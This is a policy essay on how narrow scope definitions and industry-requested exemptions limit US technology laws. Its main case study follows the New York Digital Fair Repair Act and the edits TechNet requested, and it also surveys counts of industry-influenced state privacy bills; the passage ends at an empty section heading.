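# How Industry-Requested Exemptions in Definitions Change the Reach of Technology Laws

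## How a statute's definitions set its reach

A technology law places duties on certain companies with respect to certain products, data or software. A repair law requires manufacturers to supply parts, tools and manuals to owners and independent shops. A privacy law requires businesses to tell people what data they hold about them, and an automated-decision law requires a lender or employer to tell applicants when software helped turn them down. In the United States, state legislatures pass many of these laws, which usually open with a section of definitions. A definition that sets which equipment, data, businesses or systems the duties apply to is a scope definition. Wording that excludes a thing, a business or a use from that scope is a definitional exemption. The duties never apply to whatever is excluded, so there is no breach to enforce against.

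Companies and trade associations regularly ask legislators for such exemptions. How much a request mattered depends on who asked, whether the legislature agreed, how much coverage the change removed, and whether anyone behaved differently afterwards. These facts are easy to confuse. A trade group can win the wording it asked for without removing much of a law's coverage. Most of that coverage can also be lost through a single line that no lobbyist wanted.

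Most definitions in a statute only simplify the wording, for instance by letting "department" stand for the Texas Department of Transportation. *Wagging, Not Barking* (Price, 2013) distinguishes definitions like this, which clarify the speaker's meaning, from definitions that give groups of people rights or obligations. Professional drafters are wary of definitions that create obligations. The Texas Legislative Council's *Drafting Manual* (2025), written for the staff who draft bills for Texas legislators, says never to write a rule as a definition because "this hides the provision". Its example is a definition of "qualified person" that contains the age, schooling and apprenticeship required to take an exam for dancing masters. *Definitions*, a Department of Justice Canada guide for federal drafters, adds that defining a term fundamental to a law in effect decides where the law applies,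 and advises drafters to consider moving such wording to the front of the text so people read it first.

A definition also applies everywhere the defined word appears. Narrowing it therefore shrinks every duty that uses the word, along with the penalties behind those duties, whereas softening one duty leaves the others intact. The wording of the duties doesn't change. The ordinary meaning of a word gives little protection, because a statute can define the word differently. Canada's Criminal Code defines "cattle" to include horses, pigs and goats, which the Canadian guide offers as an example to avoid.

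In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court limited the reach of the Telephone Consumer Protection Act (TCPA) by interpreting one of its definitions. The Act requires callers to get consent before they call or text people with an "automatic telephone dialing system". The parties disputed whether this term covered equipment, such as Facebook's, that sends texts to a stored list of numbers. The Court unanimously held that it did not, because a device has to use a random or sequential number generator to qualify, as Inside Privacy's *Supreme Court Narrows Meaning of TCPA Autodialer Definition* explains. Few companies use such generators, while a great deal of equipment stores lists of numbers, so the consent rule is unchanged but does not cover most of the equipment it might have governed. In response to the objection that number generators were going out of date, the Court said that it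 "cannot rewrite the TCPA to update it for modern technology" (the law firm Severson & Werson reproduces the passage).

### Ways to narrow a law

The simplest way for a definition to narrow a statute is to cover fewer products. Kansas's 2026 repair law covers products that depend on digital electronics only if their wholesale price is above $50, according to *Unlocking the Right to Repair* (2026), the law firm Faegre Drinker's comparison of repair statutes in 13 states. Earbuds with a wholesale price of $50 or less are therefore not covered, regardless of what their maker does.

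Legislators can instead narrow the class of businesses a law covers. Under the Code of Virginia's *Scope; exemptions*, the state's privacy law applies to a company only if it handles the personal data of at least 100,000 consumers in a year, or of at least 25,000 if it also earns more than half its gross revenue from selling personal data.

A start date limits a law to newer products. New York's repair law applies only to equipment made from July 2023 onward, while the comparable laws in Colorado and Minnesota reach back to July 2021. Even a start date can be ambiguous. Carter Ledyard's *Latent Ambiguities in New York's Digital Fair Repair Act as Finally Enacted* treats the meaning of New York's phrase "manufactured for the first time, and first sold or used" as a major open question. If the phrase refers to each individual unit, the law covers a phone built in 2024 to a 2022 design, but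 if it refers to the model, that phone may be exempt.

A definition can narrow a law by use, so that coverage depends on what someone is doing rather than on the thing or business involved. Virginia's privacy law protects "consumers", a term that excludes people acting in a commercial or employment context, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Virginia Consumer Data Protection Act*. The law therefore gives a person rights over her data as a shopper but not as an employee.

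Definitions can also narrow a law by listing exclusions. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) regulates automated decision-making technology (ADMT), roughly software that processes personal data to produce output for decisions about people, and excludes 14 technologies, among them calculators, firewalls and spell-checkers. The act also requires a link between the tool and the decision. Its duties apply only where the software's output "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning one about matters such as a job, a home, a loan or health care. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must also affect the outcome. An employer could run the software on every applicant without taking on these duties if the output never met both conditions.

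The remaining way is deference to another law, which takes two forms in privacy statutes. The usual example is the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal law on financial privacy. An entity-level exemption releases the whole organisation because the federal law regulates it, while a data-level exemption releases only the data that the federal law regulates. Virginia legislators put both into one clause, exempting any "financial institution or data" subject to the federal act. The two forms differ in how they treat data that a bank holds but federal law does not protect, which might include records of people who browse its website and never open an account. Those records stay under state law if the exemption is data-level, as Dinsmore's *What Bankers Need to Know to Comply with State Privacy Laws* points out, but not if it is entity-level.

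EPIC's *Privacy Law Exemptions Often Let Data Brokers Off the Hook*, from a privacy advocacy group, counted 19 general state privacy laws as of July 2025 and found that all of them exempt data or entities covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law on credit reports. In every state, the credit-reporting exemption applies to data rather than to whole entities. Some exemptions fall between these two forms. Colorado's ADMT act mostly defers to existing regulation of insurers and hospitals but applies its own rules to their hiring decisions.

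### How exemptions multiply

Few laws contain only one exemption, and the combined effect is easy to misjudge. As a hypothetical example, suppose a repair law would cover all 1,000,000 devices of some kind in use. The legislature exempts the 30% that manufacturers sell only to businesses, which leaves 700,000. It also limits the law to devices made after a start date. In the first year, only 20% of the remaining devices are that new, so the law covers 140,000.

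The first exemption excludes 30% of the million devices, and the second excludes 80% of the rest. Together they remove 86% of the devices from the law and leave 14% covered (0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14). Halving the penalty would have left all million devices covered.

The two exemptions also have different effects over time. To continue the invented example, suppose owners replace a fifth of the original devices each year, business and consumer devices are replaced at the same rate, and the total stays at a million.

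| Year | Share made after the start date | Covered with both exemptions | Covered with the date exemption only | Covered with the business exemption only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 140,000 | 200,000 | 700,000 |
| 2 | 40% | 280,000 | 400,000 | 700,000 |
| 3 | 60% | 420,000 | 600,000 | 700,000 |
| 4 | 80% | 560,000 | 800,000 | 700,000 |
| 5 | 100% | 700,000 | 1,000,000 | 700,000 |

In the first year, an advocate who could remove only one exemption would extend the law to more devices by removing the start date, which would add 560,000, than by removing the business exemption, which would add 60,000. By the fifth year the start date excludes no devices, but the business exemption still excludes 300,000 every year for as long as the law lasts. A count of devices covered at enactment will therefore overstate the lasting loss of coverage from a start date and understate the loss from a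 category exemption. How quickly a start date stops excluding devices depends on how long the product lasts, which is a few years for phones and can be decades for tractors.

The multiplication also assumes that business devices make up the same share of new devices as of old ones. If all the business devices in the example were old, the 200,000 new devices would all be consumer ones, and the business exemption would exempt no additional devices in the first year. Estimating the reach of a real law requires knowing how the exempted groups overlap, and published figures on this are rare.

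### Reasons to grant an exemption

Some exemptions repair a real defect, because scope definitions for software tend to start out very broad. Colorado's definition of ADMT covers any technology that processes personal data and computes an output that someone uses to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. Without exclusions, that would include a loan officer's pocket calculator. The same concern arose in *Duguid*, where the losing reading would have covered any equipment that stores and dials telephone numbers, including ordinary smartphones.

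Financial firms most often cite duplicated regulation to justify exemptions. NAFCU, a trade association for credit unions, asked for an exemption from California's privacy law, saying that its members already comply with Gramm-Leach-Bliley, and it has argued more generally against subjecting them to several privacy frameworks at once. That argument supports a data-level exemption well but an entity-level one less well, because an entity-level exemption also covers data that the federal law does not regulate.

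Clarifying vague terms is a third reason, and drafting manuals treat it as a proper use of definitions. The Texas office's examples include "'Vehicle' does not include roller skates", which settles a doubt and harms nobody. Security is the hardest reason to judge from outside. New York's repair law does not require manufacturers to provide tools that would disable an anti-theft lock without the owner's consent, and that exemption is hard to object to. Manufacturers have made much broader safety and intellectual property arguments, though. According to Faegre Drinker, the Federal Trade Commission accepted the importance of intellectual property in a 2021 report to Congress but found many of the other justifications for repair restrictions less persuasive.

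### Telling a clarification from a loss of purpose

Almost any exemption comes with a respectable reason, so it helps to examine the effect of its wording. The most useful questions are whether the excluded thing causes the harm that the law addresses, whether the exemption has a limiting condition, and who decides whether it applies.

Roller skates and spell-checkers pass the harm test easily. Data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information, are a worse case. EPIC argues that the credit and financial exemptions in state privacy laws let brokers cause the harms that the two federal acts exist to prevent. One weakness of the test is that people disagree about what the harm was. Duguid's side described it as intrusive, unwanted calls, which would include texts a machine sends from a stored list. The Court tied the definition to the narrower dangers of random and sequential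 dialing, such as machines ringing emergency lines or tying up every line at one business, and texts from a stored list don't pose those dangers. Someone applying this test should state the harm, preferably from the legislature's own findings, before looking at the exemption.

A limiting condition is an "unless" or "only if" clause that brings an exempted technology back under the law when someone uses it in a stated way. Colorado exempts spreadsheets only if they need human analysis and contain no machine learning. It exempts chatbots only if nobody markets, configures or intends them for consequential decisions and an acceptable use policy forbids that use. An employer that sets up a chatbot to screen applicants loses the exemption. Colorado exempts databases without any condition, so the law's reach may depend heavily on whether a vendor can plausibly describe a scoring product as a database.

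In practice, a company first decides for itself whether an exemption applies, and a regulator or court reviews that decision later, if at all. This is tolerable when the exemption depends on a fact that outsiders can check, such as a price or a date of manufacture. It is riskier when the exemption depends on something the company controls, such as its contracts, its marketing or its own estimate of how much a score influenced a manager's decision.

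The three tests can give conflicting results. An entity-level exemption for banks does well on the last one, because federal law determines who is a financial institution. It does badly on the other two, because it exempts data that no financial privacy law protects and has no condition that would bring that data back under the statute. A missing condition seems the most useful warning sign of the three, because anyone can check for it by reading the text.

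### When definitions change

Definitions can change at several points in a bill's life, and each leaves a different record. Much is settled before a bill exists. In Colorado, a task force convened by the governor spent six months on a policy framework, and the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Committee Unanimously Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework* describes the ADMT bill as enacting many of the task force's recommendations. Changes made in committee are easier to trace. The hearing summary from the Colorado General Assembly (2026) records that the sponsors distributed two numbered amendments before the witnesses spoke.

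A less familiar chance to change a definition comes after both chambers have passed a bill and before the governor signs it. In New York, the governor can make a signature depend on agreed changes, which the legislature then enacts in a follow-up law called a chapter amendment. The New York State Senate's *S. 1320* amended the state's repair law in this way. It removed a $10 price floor, which widened the definition slightly, but added the July 2023 start date and an exemption for products sold under business or government contracts, which narrowed it much more. The contract exemption does not apply to products that a retailer also sells directly.

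After enactment, agencies can change a definition's reach by rule. Colorado's attorney general may clarify what "materially influence" means, including through presumptions and objective indicators, after public notice, written comment and at least one hearing. The legislature does not vote on the rule. Courts can also settle a definition's reach without changing its text, as the Supreme Court did in *Duguid*.

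Legislatures can later amend a law, and the changes do not always favour industry. In May 2025 Montana enacted a bill that replaced the broad exemption for financial institutions in its privacy law with targeted carve-outs. Bloomberg Government's *What Financial Institutions Must Know About Evolving Privacy Laws* (2025) identifies Montana as the first state to do so, and Connecticut followed within weeks. The Montana bill also widened the law by lowering the size thresholds for businesses, according to Baird Holm's *State Data Privacy Law Update* (2025). In New York, the State Assembly's *NY A08955* (2024) proposed changing the manufacture date in the state's repair law and repealing some of the limitations. The bill went to a committee in January 2024, but the law's text in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 399-NN*, as of January 2026, still has the July 2023 date.

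## Drafts and letters: the New York repair law

New York's Digital Fair Repair Act of 2022 is probably the best-documented case of a trade association's wording becoming law. Repair advocates gave reporters the association's marked-up copy of the bill, and an aide to one of the sponsors confirmed it was genuine. The state publishes each version of the text, so anyone can compare the changes the association requested with the final law.

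### Concessions before the vote

Senator Neil Breslin introduced the bill in February 2021, and Assemblymember Patricia Fahy sponsored the Assembly's version. The first text, the New York State Senate's *Digital Fair Repair Act* (2021), covered any product that needed digital electronics to function, except motor vehicles and medical equipment. The Senate passed it 49 to 14 on June 10, 2021. Resource Recycling, a trade publication, reported that it was the first right-to-repair bill to pass a floor vote in any legislative chamber. The session ended the same day, and the Assembly never voted on the bill.

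A year later the sponsors had agreed to exclude much more. The amended version of the New York State Senate's *Digital Fair Repair Act* (2021) exempts home appliances, police and fire radios, and all off-road equipment, including tractors, mining machines, garden equipment, portable generators and power tools. A broad coalition of manufacturers opposed the bill that spring, according to The Markup's investigation *How Big Tech Rewrote the Nation's First Cellphone Repair Law*, published jointly with Grist. Fahy told the reporters that the sponsors made many changes "to get it over the finish line", and defended the narrower bill on the ground that small devices were where consumers would get "the biggest bang" for their money.

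Figures published by iFixit, a website of repair guides, give Fahy some support. Eight of the ten devices that New Yorkers most often tried to repair in 2020 were small consumer electronics, with cellphones and laptops at the top. This evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because most people who consult iFixit think they can do the repair at home, and a farmer locked out of a combine's software probably isn't among them.

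The duties on manufacturers grew as the list of covered products shrank. The 2021 text let manufacturers charge independent shops the same price for tools that their authorized shops paid, but the 2022 text made tools free. The 2022 text also added security codes and passwords to the documentation that manufacturers had to hand over, and it counted any software that pairs a part with a device as a tool. Some devices reject a replacement part until the maker's software pairs it with the device.

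The Assembly's version was amended twice in May 2022, the second time on May 27, according to the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A7006B*. The Senate passed the bill by 59 to 4 on June 1. The Assembly passed it on June 3, by 145 to 1 in the count reported that day and 147 to 2 in the final tally listed in LegiScan's *Votes*. Communications Daily's *NY Becomes First State to Pass Electronics Right-to-Repair Bill* (2022) reported that Angelo Morinello, a Republican member, thanked Fahy on the floor for changes made in committee. Opposition in the Senate had fallen from 14 votes to 4 in a year. The concessions presumably explain part of that drop, and another year of campaigning may explain some of it too. Breslin said the manufacturers' lobbyists admitted in private that they had not expected the bill to pass.

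### TechNet's redline

Apple, IBM and TechNet, a trade association whose members include Apple, Google, Samsung and HP, then wrote to Governor Kathy Hochul in July and August 2022 asking her to veto the bill. TechNet met frequently with the governor between June and December, according to state lobbying records. When no veto came, TechNet sent a redline, a copy of the bill marked with the additions and deletions it wanted. Hochul's office forwarded the redline to repair advocates for their reaction. The advocates passed it to Fahy's staff, who sent it to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Repair.org, one of the advocacy groups, later gave the drafts and emails to Grist.

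Microsoft, by contrast, "constantly tried to reach out" to cooperate on the bill, according to Fahy. In a November letter to the governor, the company requested several edits but did not ask for a veto. The Markup does not list those edits, so it is unclear how far they overlapped with TechNet's. Lobbyists for Microsoft, Apple and Google met with the governor.

Hochul signed the act on December 28, 2022, in the form the legislature had passed in June. Her signing memorandum summarized the agreed changes, which the legislature then enacted through a chapter amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2023). The amendment became chapter 48 of that year's laws on March 3, according to LegiScan's *NY A01285*. The Markup is referring to this agreed revision when it writes that TechNet's edits appeared in the bill Hochul signed. It found that many of the edits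 had survived verbatim.

| Subject | Text passed in June and signed in December 2022 | TechNet's request | Agreement at signing | Chapter amendment, March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older products | Covered if sold or used in the state | Cover future products only | Start date of July 1, 2023 | Covers products first made, and first sold or used in the state, from July 1, 2023 |
| Business and government sales | Covered | Exempt products sold only under such contracts | Exempt unless retailers also sell the product | The same, inside the definition of equipment |
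| Printed circuit boards | Covered as replacement parts | Exclude, because of counterfeiting | Excluded | Excluded from "part" where they may allow illegal device cloning |
| Assemblies | No clause | Allow in place of single parts that pose a "safety risk" | Allowed where faulty installation raises the risk of injury | Allowed where single components may pose a heightened safety risk if badly installed |
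| Security locks | Makers must supply what a repairer needs to reset a lock disabled during repair | Delete the duty | Deleted | Deleted, along with "security codes, passwords" in the definition of documentation |
| Warranty notice | None | Require one from independent shops | Required | Independent shops must give customers a notice and publish it |

The edits in the first two rows change scope definitions, and those in the last three change duties. The circuit-board edit falls in between. It changes the definition of "part," which determines what a manufacturer must supply, while the definition of "equipment" determines which devices the law covers. A phone is still covered, but its owner can't demand the circuit board.

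### Who lost coverage

The start date removed the most coverage at first. Under the June text, every working phone and laptop in New York would have been covered when the act took effect at the end of December 2023, but the oldest device covered by the revised text was then only six months old. Consumer Reports' *New York Governor signs historic digital right to repair bill into law* called the act a very significant victory but noted that the earlier draft would have covered many more devices. The U.S. Public Interest Research Group estimates that New Yorkers throw away about 23,600 cellphones a day, or 8.6 million a year, and very few of those thrown away in the act's first year can have been new enough to qualify. The loss has shrunk since, because by December 2026 the oldest covered phones are more than three years old, about the age at which many people replace them.

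The contract exemption does not fade in this way. It depends on how the manufacturer sells a product, although press accounts often describe it as exempting equipment that only businesses or governments use. The law still covers a laptop model sold in shops when a bank buys ten thousand of them, but it does not cover a server sold only by contract. The retail clause limits the exemption by bringing some business equipment back under the law, but manufacturers largely control whether the clause applies because they decide which models to sell through retailers.

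Firms that service data centres lost the most. Todd Bone, the president of XS International, which maintains network and data-centre equipment for corporations and the federal government, told Grist that the contract exemption left the law offering "nothing" to the business. A separate exemption in the chapter amendment covers commercial and industrial electrical equipment, including backup power supplies and power distribution units, which are standard in data centres. Repealing the contract exemption alone would not bring that equipment under the law.

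Electric bicycles were also excluded at the same stage, as were home security devices and alarm systems. There is less evidence about who asked for these exclusions, because the published redline is TechNet's and The Markup does not list them among TechNet's requests. SecurityInfoWatch (2023) connects the alarm exemption with the Security Industry Association, a trade group that followed the bill through the 2022 session. Both exclusions were adopted, but the claim that industry requested them rests partly on inference.

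The bicycle exclusion is oddly worded because it exempts companies rather than products. It releases "an electronic bicycle manufacturer, distributor, importer, retailer or dealer", without the limit in the parallel exclusion for carmakers, which applies only when they are "acting in such capacity". Read literally, the bicycle clause would leave a company that made both phones and electric bicycles with no obligations under the law for its phones, though a court would probably resist that reading. The sponsors' own June 2022 clause on off-road equipment also lacks the limit.

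Another change to the scope definition, which attracted little attention, limits the revised act to hardware whose maker already provides parts, tools and documentation through its own staff or authorized repairers. A company that only replaces broken units has no duty to help anyone else repair them. There is a reasonable argument for this, since such a company may have no repair materials to share. But a manufacturer can also avoid the law's requirements by closing its repair service, and a repair law would arguably do the most good for products that nobody repairs.

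The sponsors themselves accepted most of the act's product exclusions and defended the choice, although later commentary has tended to blame the governor and lobbyists for every gap. Techdirt's *NY's 'Right To Repair' Law Was Neutered By Lobbyists And Governor Hochul* (2024) attributed the loss of cars, medical devices, farm machinery, electric bicycles, alarms and power tools to changes made after passage. Only electric bicycles and alarms were lost that way. The legislature had already excluded the other four, and the exclusions for cars and medical devices date from the first draft. Manufacturers had also pressed for exclusions in the spring, so the industry is not blameless.

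### What manufacturers no longer had to supply

The remaining edits kept devices covered but reduced what manufacturers had to provide. The most disputed edit concerned security locks. Under the June text, a manufacturer had to give owners and independent shops whatever they needed to reset a lock that a repair had disabled, and could do so through "appropriate secure release systems". In her signing memorandum, quoted in Engadget's *New York's governor signs watered-down right-to-repair bill*, Hochul overstated this as a requirement to provide passwords and security codes "to the public". iClarified's *New York Governor Kathy Hochul 'Sabotages' Right to Repair Bill* reproduces her stated reason, that "technical issues" in the bill could endanger safety and security and raise the risk of injury during repairs.

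FTC staff thought the deletion could produce a "hollow right to repair", in which a shop legally obtains and fits the part but the device still does not work. TechNet's Northeast director, Chris Gilrein, replied that the bill as passed "presented unacceptable risks to consumer data privacy and safety" and that TechNet's changes "addressed the most egregious security issues". *Gov. Hochul Got It Wrong on Cybersecurity And Repair*, from SecuRepairs, a group of security professionals who favour repair laws, celebrated the signing but rejected the governor's security reasoning.

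The worry about thieves unlocking stolen phones is legitimate, but it doesn't explain why the legislature deleted the duty to reset locks. The chapter amendment's anti-theft clause already deals with that worry, so the legislature could have kept the duty for repairs that the owner had approved.

The case for assemblies is stronger, because someone who punctures a lithium battery while prying it loose can start a fire, and selling the battery already fixed to its housing may well prevent injuries. FTC staff objected that the clause "could be easily abused by a manufacturer". The June text tied the terms for independent shops to the best terms that authorized shops received, so a manufacturer that sold single batteries to authorized shops would have had to sell them to independent shops too. Under the amendment it can give authorized shops the battery and everyone else a larger and more expensive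 assembly. The wording also loosened between the signing and the amendment. The test in the memorandum, as the law firm Proskauer quotes it, was whether faulty installation "heightens the risk of injury". Under the enacted clause, it is enough that components "may pose a heightened safety risk", and in practice the manufacturer is the first to judge whether they do.

iClarified warned that a manufacturer could refuse to sell a chip and offer a whole logic board instead. Combining two of TechNet's edits could leave the customer worse off than that. A manufacturer might claim that a chip is too risky to install alone and must come on its board, and then claim that the board is not a "part" at all because someone could use it to clone a device. Both claims would have to survive a challenge from the attorney general, who alone enforces the act, but an owner with a broken phone is unlikely to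 wait for one.

Several less visible edits affected prices and tools. Manufacturers originally had to offer parts on terms matching the best that any authorized shop received, but now the terms need only be "reasonable". They may also require internet access to use a repair tool. At TechNet's request, their duty not to obstruct the use of tools now refers to repairs with their own parts. Jessa Jones, who founded the independent shop iPad Rehab near Rochester, singled out this last change because it lets a manufacturer release tools that work only with parts it sells and controls.

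Unlike the rest of the act, the warranty notice requirement places a new duty on independent shops. They must tell each customer that they are not authorized by the manufacturer and that their repair may affect the warranty. The notice also helps the shops somewhat, since it must state that federal law forbids a warranty from requiring authorized repair.

Dan Salsburg, a chief counsel at the FTC, told Fahy's office that the edits had "a common theme" of keeping manufacturers in control of the market for repairing their products. This was a staff opinion in an email, and the Commission never ruled on the edits, but Salsburg's view matches the agency's published position. In *New York's Digital Fair Repair Act*, a letter sent to Fahy in August, FTC office heads Levine and Wilkins (2022) wrote that the Commission's 2021 report had found "scant evidence" for manufacturers' justifications, including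 those about safety and cybersecurity. It is unclear from the published account whether the governor's staff read the comments sent to Fahy's office before agreeing to the changes.

TechNet never called the result a win. Gilrein disputed that the final version favoured the industry and described the law as "a state-mandated transfer of intellectual property". Other evidence suggests that manufacturers found the law acceptable. Government Technology reported that industry lobbyists were apparently content with the changes. *Repair with Caution* (2024), from the App Association, another industry group, argued that many states had got repair law wrong but cited New York's as one that seemed to balance access with security.

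### Attempts to restore the text

Fahy tried to undo the changes within weeks of the act taking effect. Techdirt quoted her complaint that there was "very little resemblance" between what the legislature had passed and what the governor had signed. Her January 2024 Assembly bill, which Resource Recycling described as an attempt to close the law's loopholes, stalled in committee. Fahy then moved to the Senate, where she introduced a successor in February 2025, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2025).

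The 2025 bill would restore some of the lost text by repealing the contract exemption, the circuit-board exclusion and the clause on assemblies. It would also move the start date back two years to July 2021, although the text passed in 2022 had no such date. The bill would not restore the duty to reset security locks, and it would keep the exemptions for alarms and electric bicycles. It goes further than the 2022 text in one respect, because it would repeal the exemption for home appliances that the sponsors had conceded.

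The Senate passed it on June 12, 2025, and sent it to an Assembly committee, according to Open States' *S 4655*, but it got no further that year. BillTrack50's *NY S04655* shows it back before the Senate's consumer protection committee on January 7, 2026, and LegiList's *A 8405* shows the Assembly's companion bill in committee on the same date. The exemptions took a few months to win after the act passed, but they have been much harder to remove. Three years after the governor signed the act, only the Senate had voted to reverse part of the agreement, and all the exemptions were still law.

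### The limits of lobbying papers

For the changes in the redline, the documents establish who requested each one and whether it was adopted. Wording that appears first in a trade association's draft and then, slightly rephrased, in a statute did not get there by coincidence. The record is somewhat biased because it came from TechNet's opponents and the reporting focuses on the edits that succeeded. The only request known to have failed outright was the largest, for a veto. Advocates and Fahy's staff also wrote a counterproposal, but without its text, outsiders cannot tell which of TechNet's edits it softened.

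The papers cannot establish what would have happened if TechNet had sent nothing. Hochul might have signed the June text without changes, or vetoed it, as Apple and IBM wanted. Both chambers had passed the bill by far more than the two-thirds needed to override a veto, but the session was over, and legislative leaders would have had to fight a governor of their own party. The governor's own staff might also have had similar worries about passwords and batteries and asked for changes in different words. In that case TechNet supplied the wording, but some narrowing would have happened anyway. This seems more plausible for the security locks than for the business-contract exemption, which has no obvious connection to the safety reasons the governor gave.

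The history of other repair bills gives some reason to think that a narrowed law was better than the likely alternative, but those bills never passed a legislature, and New York's had already passed both chambers by enormous margins when the redline arrived. SecuRepairs counts more than 100 repair bills in 40 states since 2014 that manufacturers kept from reaching a vote. Mia Gregerson, who was sponsoring a repair bill in Washington State, said of New York that the first state sometimes has to "pass something very small". Comparing New York's case with a similar request elsewhere, such as the one made over Colorado's 2026 repair bill, is a better test of what lobbying changed. Product scorecards show better what manufacturers did for the devices that stayed covered.

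## Counts of industry-backed bills across legislatures

Reporters could study TechNet's edits in New York only because repair advocates gave them the redline. Most bills leave no such record, so the case is weak evidence of how common the practice is. Journalists, advocacy groups and political scientists have tried to measure the practice, but hardly any have counted exemptions. Their figures vary widely, mainly because some counted bills that resemble text the industry likes, others counted bills that a company helped write or weaken, and others counted lobbyists.

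### Bills that resemble Virginia's

In spring 2021, The Markup's *Big Tech Is Pushing States to Pass Privacy Laws* reviewed bills, committee testimony and lobbying records in more than 20 states. It classed 14 of 20 proposed privacy bills as using the same framework as Virginia's new law, which an Amazon lobbyist had drafted, or a weaker one. A bill counted if it let companies track people unless they opted out and gave people no right to sue, or if it did not address those points. These criteria do not cover scope definitions, so a bill could copy Virginia's exemption for banks word for word and still be left out because it let people sue.

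The reporters found direct links between lobbying and these provisions in only four states (Connecticut, Florida, Oklahoma and Washington), plus a Texas bill that industry pressure had weakened. The sponsors of the Illinois and Kentucky bills told them they had not consulted industry. They had looked to other states for ideas, and their bills ended up close to Virginia's text. The Markup therefore had 14 cases of resemblance and five of traceable influence. The count of 14 is valid for resemblance, but it doesn't measure how many sponsors did what a company asked, because a legislator can copy a lobbyist's draft without ever meeting a lobbyist.

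The evidence for a later figure, 17 states with "industry-drafted" laws, is much thinner. Color of Change gives it in *The Tech Industry Playbook To Pass Weak, Ineffectual State 'Privacy' Laws*, a 2025 paper that EPIC hosts on its website and that urges Massachusetts lawmakers to pass a stronger bill. The paper neither lists the 17 states nor explains how it classified them. Color of Change probably started with the 19 general state privacy laws that EPIC counted in July 2025 and subtracted California's and Maryland's, which the paper treats as "citizen-centric". If so, the 17 include Montana, which the paper praises for resisting industry pressure. Virginia's is the only law for which the paper cites evidence that a company wrote the text.

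The industry's own count is higher. BSA's *2026 Models of State Privacy Legislation* (2026), a position paper from a software trade association, says 21 of 22 state privacy laws follow one basic structural model, with California as the exception. BSA adds that some states strengthened the model's protections and others narrowed them. Critics and companies therefore roughly agree that the laws share a structure, but they disagree about how good the laws are. EPIC and the U.S. PIRG Education Fund graded the 14 laws that existed in early 2024, failed half of them and gave none an A, according to The Record's *State privacy laws have been crippled by big tech, new report says* (2024). One of their criteria was how strongly a law defines personal data and the businesses it covers. That makes the scorecard more relevant to exemptions than the other counts, although the groups chose the criteria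 themselves and a single letter grade doesn't show how much the definitions contributed.

### Amazon's papers and the lobbying registers

*How Amazon's lobbyists are killing U.S. consumer privacy protections* (Reuters, 2021) draws on hundreds of the company's internal papers. The reporters also interviewed over 70 people, among them lobbyists, campaigners, legislators and their aides. Reuters concluded that Amazon had killed or undermined privacy protections in more than three dozen bills across 25 states. In one internal document from 2018, Amazon celebrated killing or weakening bills in "over 20 states". In another, about California's privacy bill, the company wrote that it preferred no regulation but that, if a law was inevitable, "we will seek amendment language to narrow any new requirements". California passed the bill anyway, and a former employee told Reuters that the company considered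 this a major failure.

These papers are excellent evidence of what Amazon wanted but weaker evidence of what it achieved. They are largely lobbyists' reports to their own executives, in a department that circulated each employee's performance figures every quarter. For example, the policy team claimed to have defeated an Illinois bill on location tracking "by obtaining a veto from the governor". The governor cited job losses, as did a trade group's letter that Amazon had sent to his office, but a Republican governor may have raised that concern without prompting. Amazon replied that the reporting relied on early, incomplete drafts and that the 2018 document was out of date. The total also combines killed bills with weakened ones, and only the weakened ones could be evidence of narrowed definitions.

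Lobbying registers measure how much effort industry puts into influencing bills. Feathers and Ng (2022), in *Tech Industry Groups Are Watering Down Attempts at Privacy Regulation*, counted 445 lobbyists and lobbying firms representing five large technology companies and two trade groups in 31 states that were considering privacy bills. They said this was probably an undercount because several states lacked current records. POLITICO (2024) found that one of the trade groups, the State Privacy and Security Coalition, had lobbied in at least 32 states, and that its outside counsel, Andrew Kingman, had fought tougher rules or supported business-friendly ones in at least 22.

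Feathers and Ng concluded that secrecy makes it impossible to quantify how this lobbying changed the laws, but they could identify what the companies asked for. One of the main requests was a narrow definition of "selling" data. Such a definition limits the law's scope, because if handing data to an advertising partner is not a sale, a person's right to opt out of sales doesn't cover it.

### Seven chosen states

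In *Laboratories of Capture*, Zeng, Keesing and Sunderland studied seven states for Issue One, a political reform group. They watched hearings, read bills and compared companies' lobbying before and after a privacy bill appeared. Virginia, Connecticut, Utah and Montana passed laws, while the bills in Washington, Alaska and Maine failed. They see industry influence in all seven states, including Montana, where the sponsor resisted much of what lobbyists wanted. But they picked the states to show how the lobbying works, so the study doesn't show how common this influence is across legislatures. Issue One's press release, *How Big Tech's Lobbying Blitzes Captured State Privacy Laws*, goes further and refers to "dozens" of captured bills.

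Most of the spending figures are hard to interpret. Microsoft's lobbying spending in Washington State rose from about $389,000 in 2018 to just over $1 million in 2019, the year of the privacy bill, but a company of that size lobbies its home state on many subjects. Maine's records are easier to interpret because the state requires clients to name the bills they lobby on. Lobbyists filed 256 reports on one 2024 privacy bill, more than on any other bill that session, including the state budget.

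Written testimony from 35 groups on the Maine bill also gives a rough count of exemption requests. Zeng and colleagues name five groups that wanted exemptions for industries already under federal law: two insurance interests, a bankers' association, a debt-buyers' association and a trade group for consumer health products. Another five, including Microsoft and Kingman's coalition, wanted clearer definitions of terms such as "sensitive data", which could widen or narrow a law depending on the wording. Technology companies were therefore not the main source of the exemption requests. Neither this bill nor a milder competing bill passed, so it is unclear which requests legislators would have granted.

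No industry-written privacy bill passed anywhere in 2025, according to the same paper, which took this as a sign that legislators were pushing back. That changed in 2026 if laws that resemble industry-written ones are counted. Oklahoma's House sponsor had accepted a "Virginia-esque" bill in 2021, which failed, but in March 2026 the state enacted a law that follows Virginia's in most respects, according to the National Law Review. Alabama, Louisiana and Vermont had also enacted privacy laws by June, according to Codamail's *US State Privacy Laws*. But Bloomberg Government's *Protecting Geolocation Data Emerges as State Privacy Priority* (2026) found that at least six states without a general privacy law were considering bans on the sale of precise location data.

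### From requests to amendments

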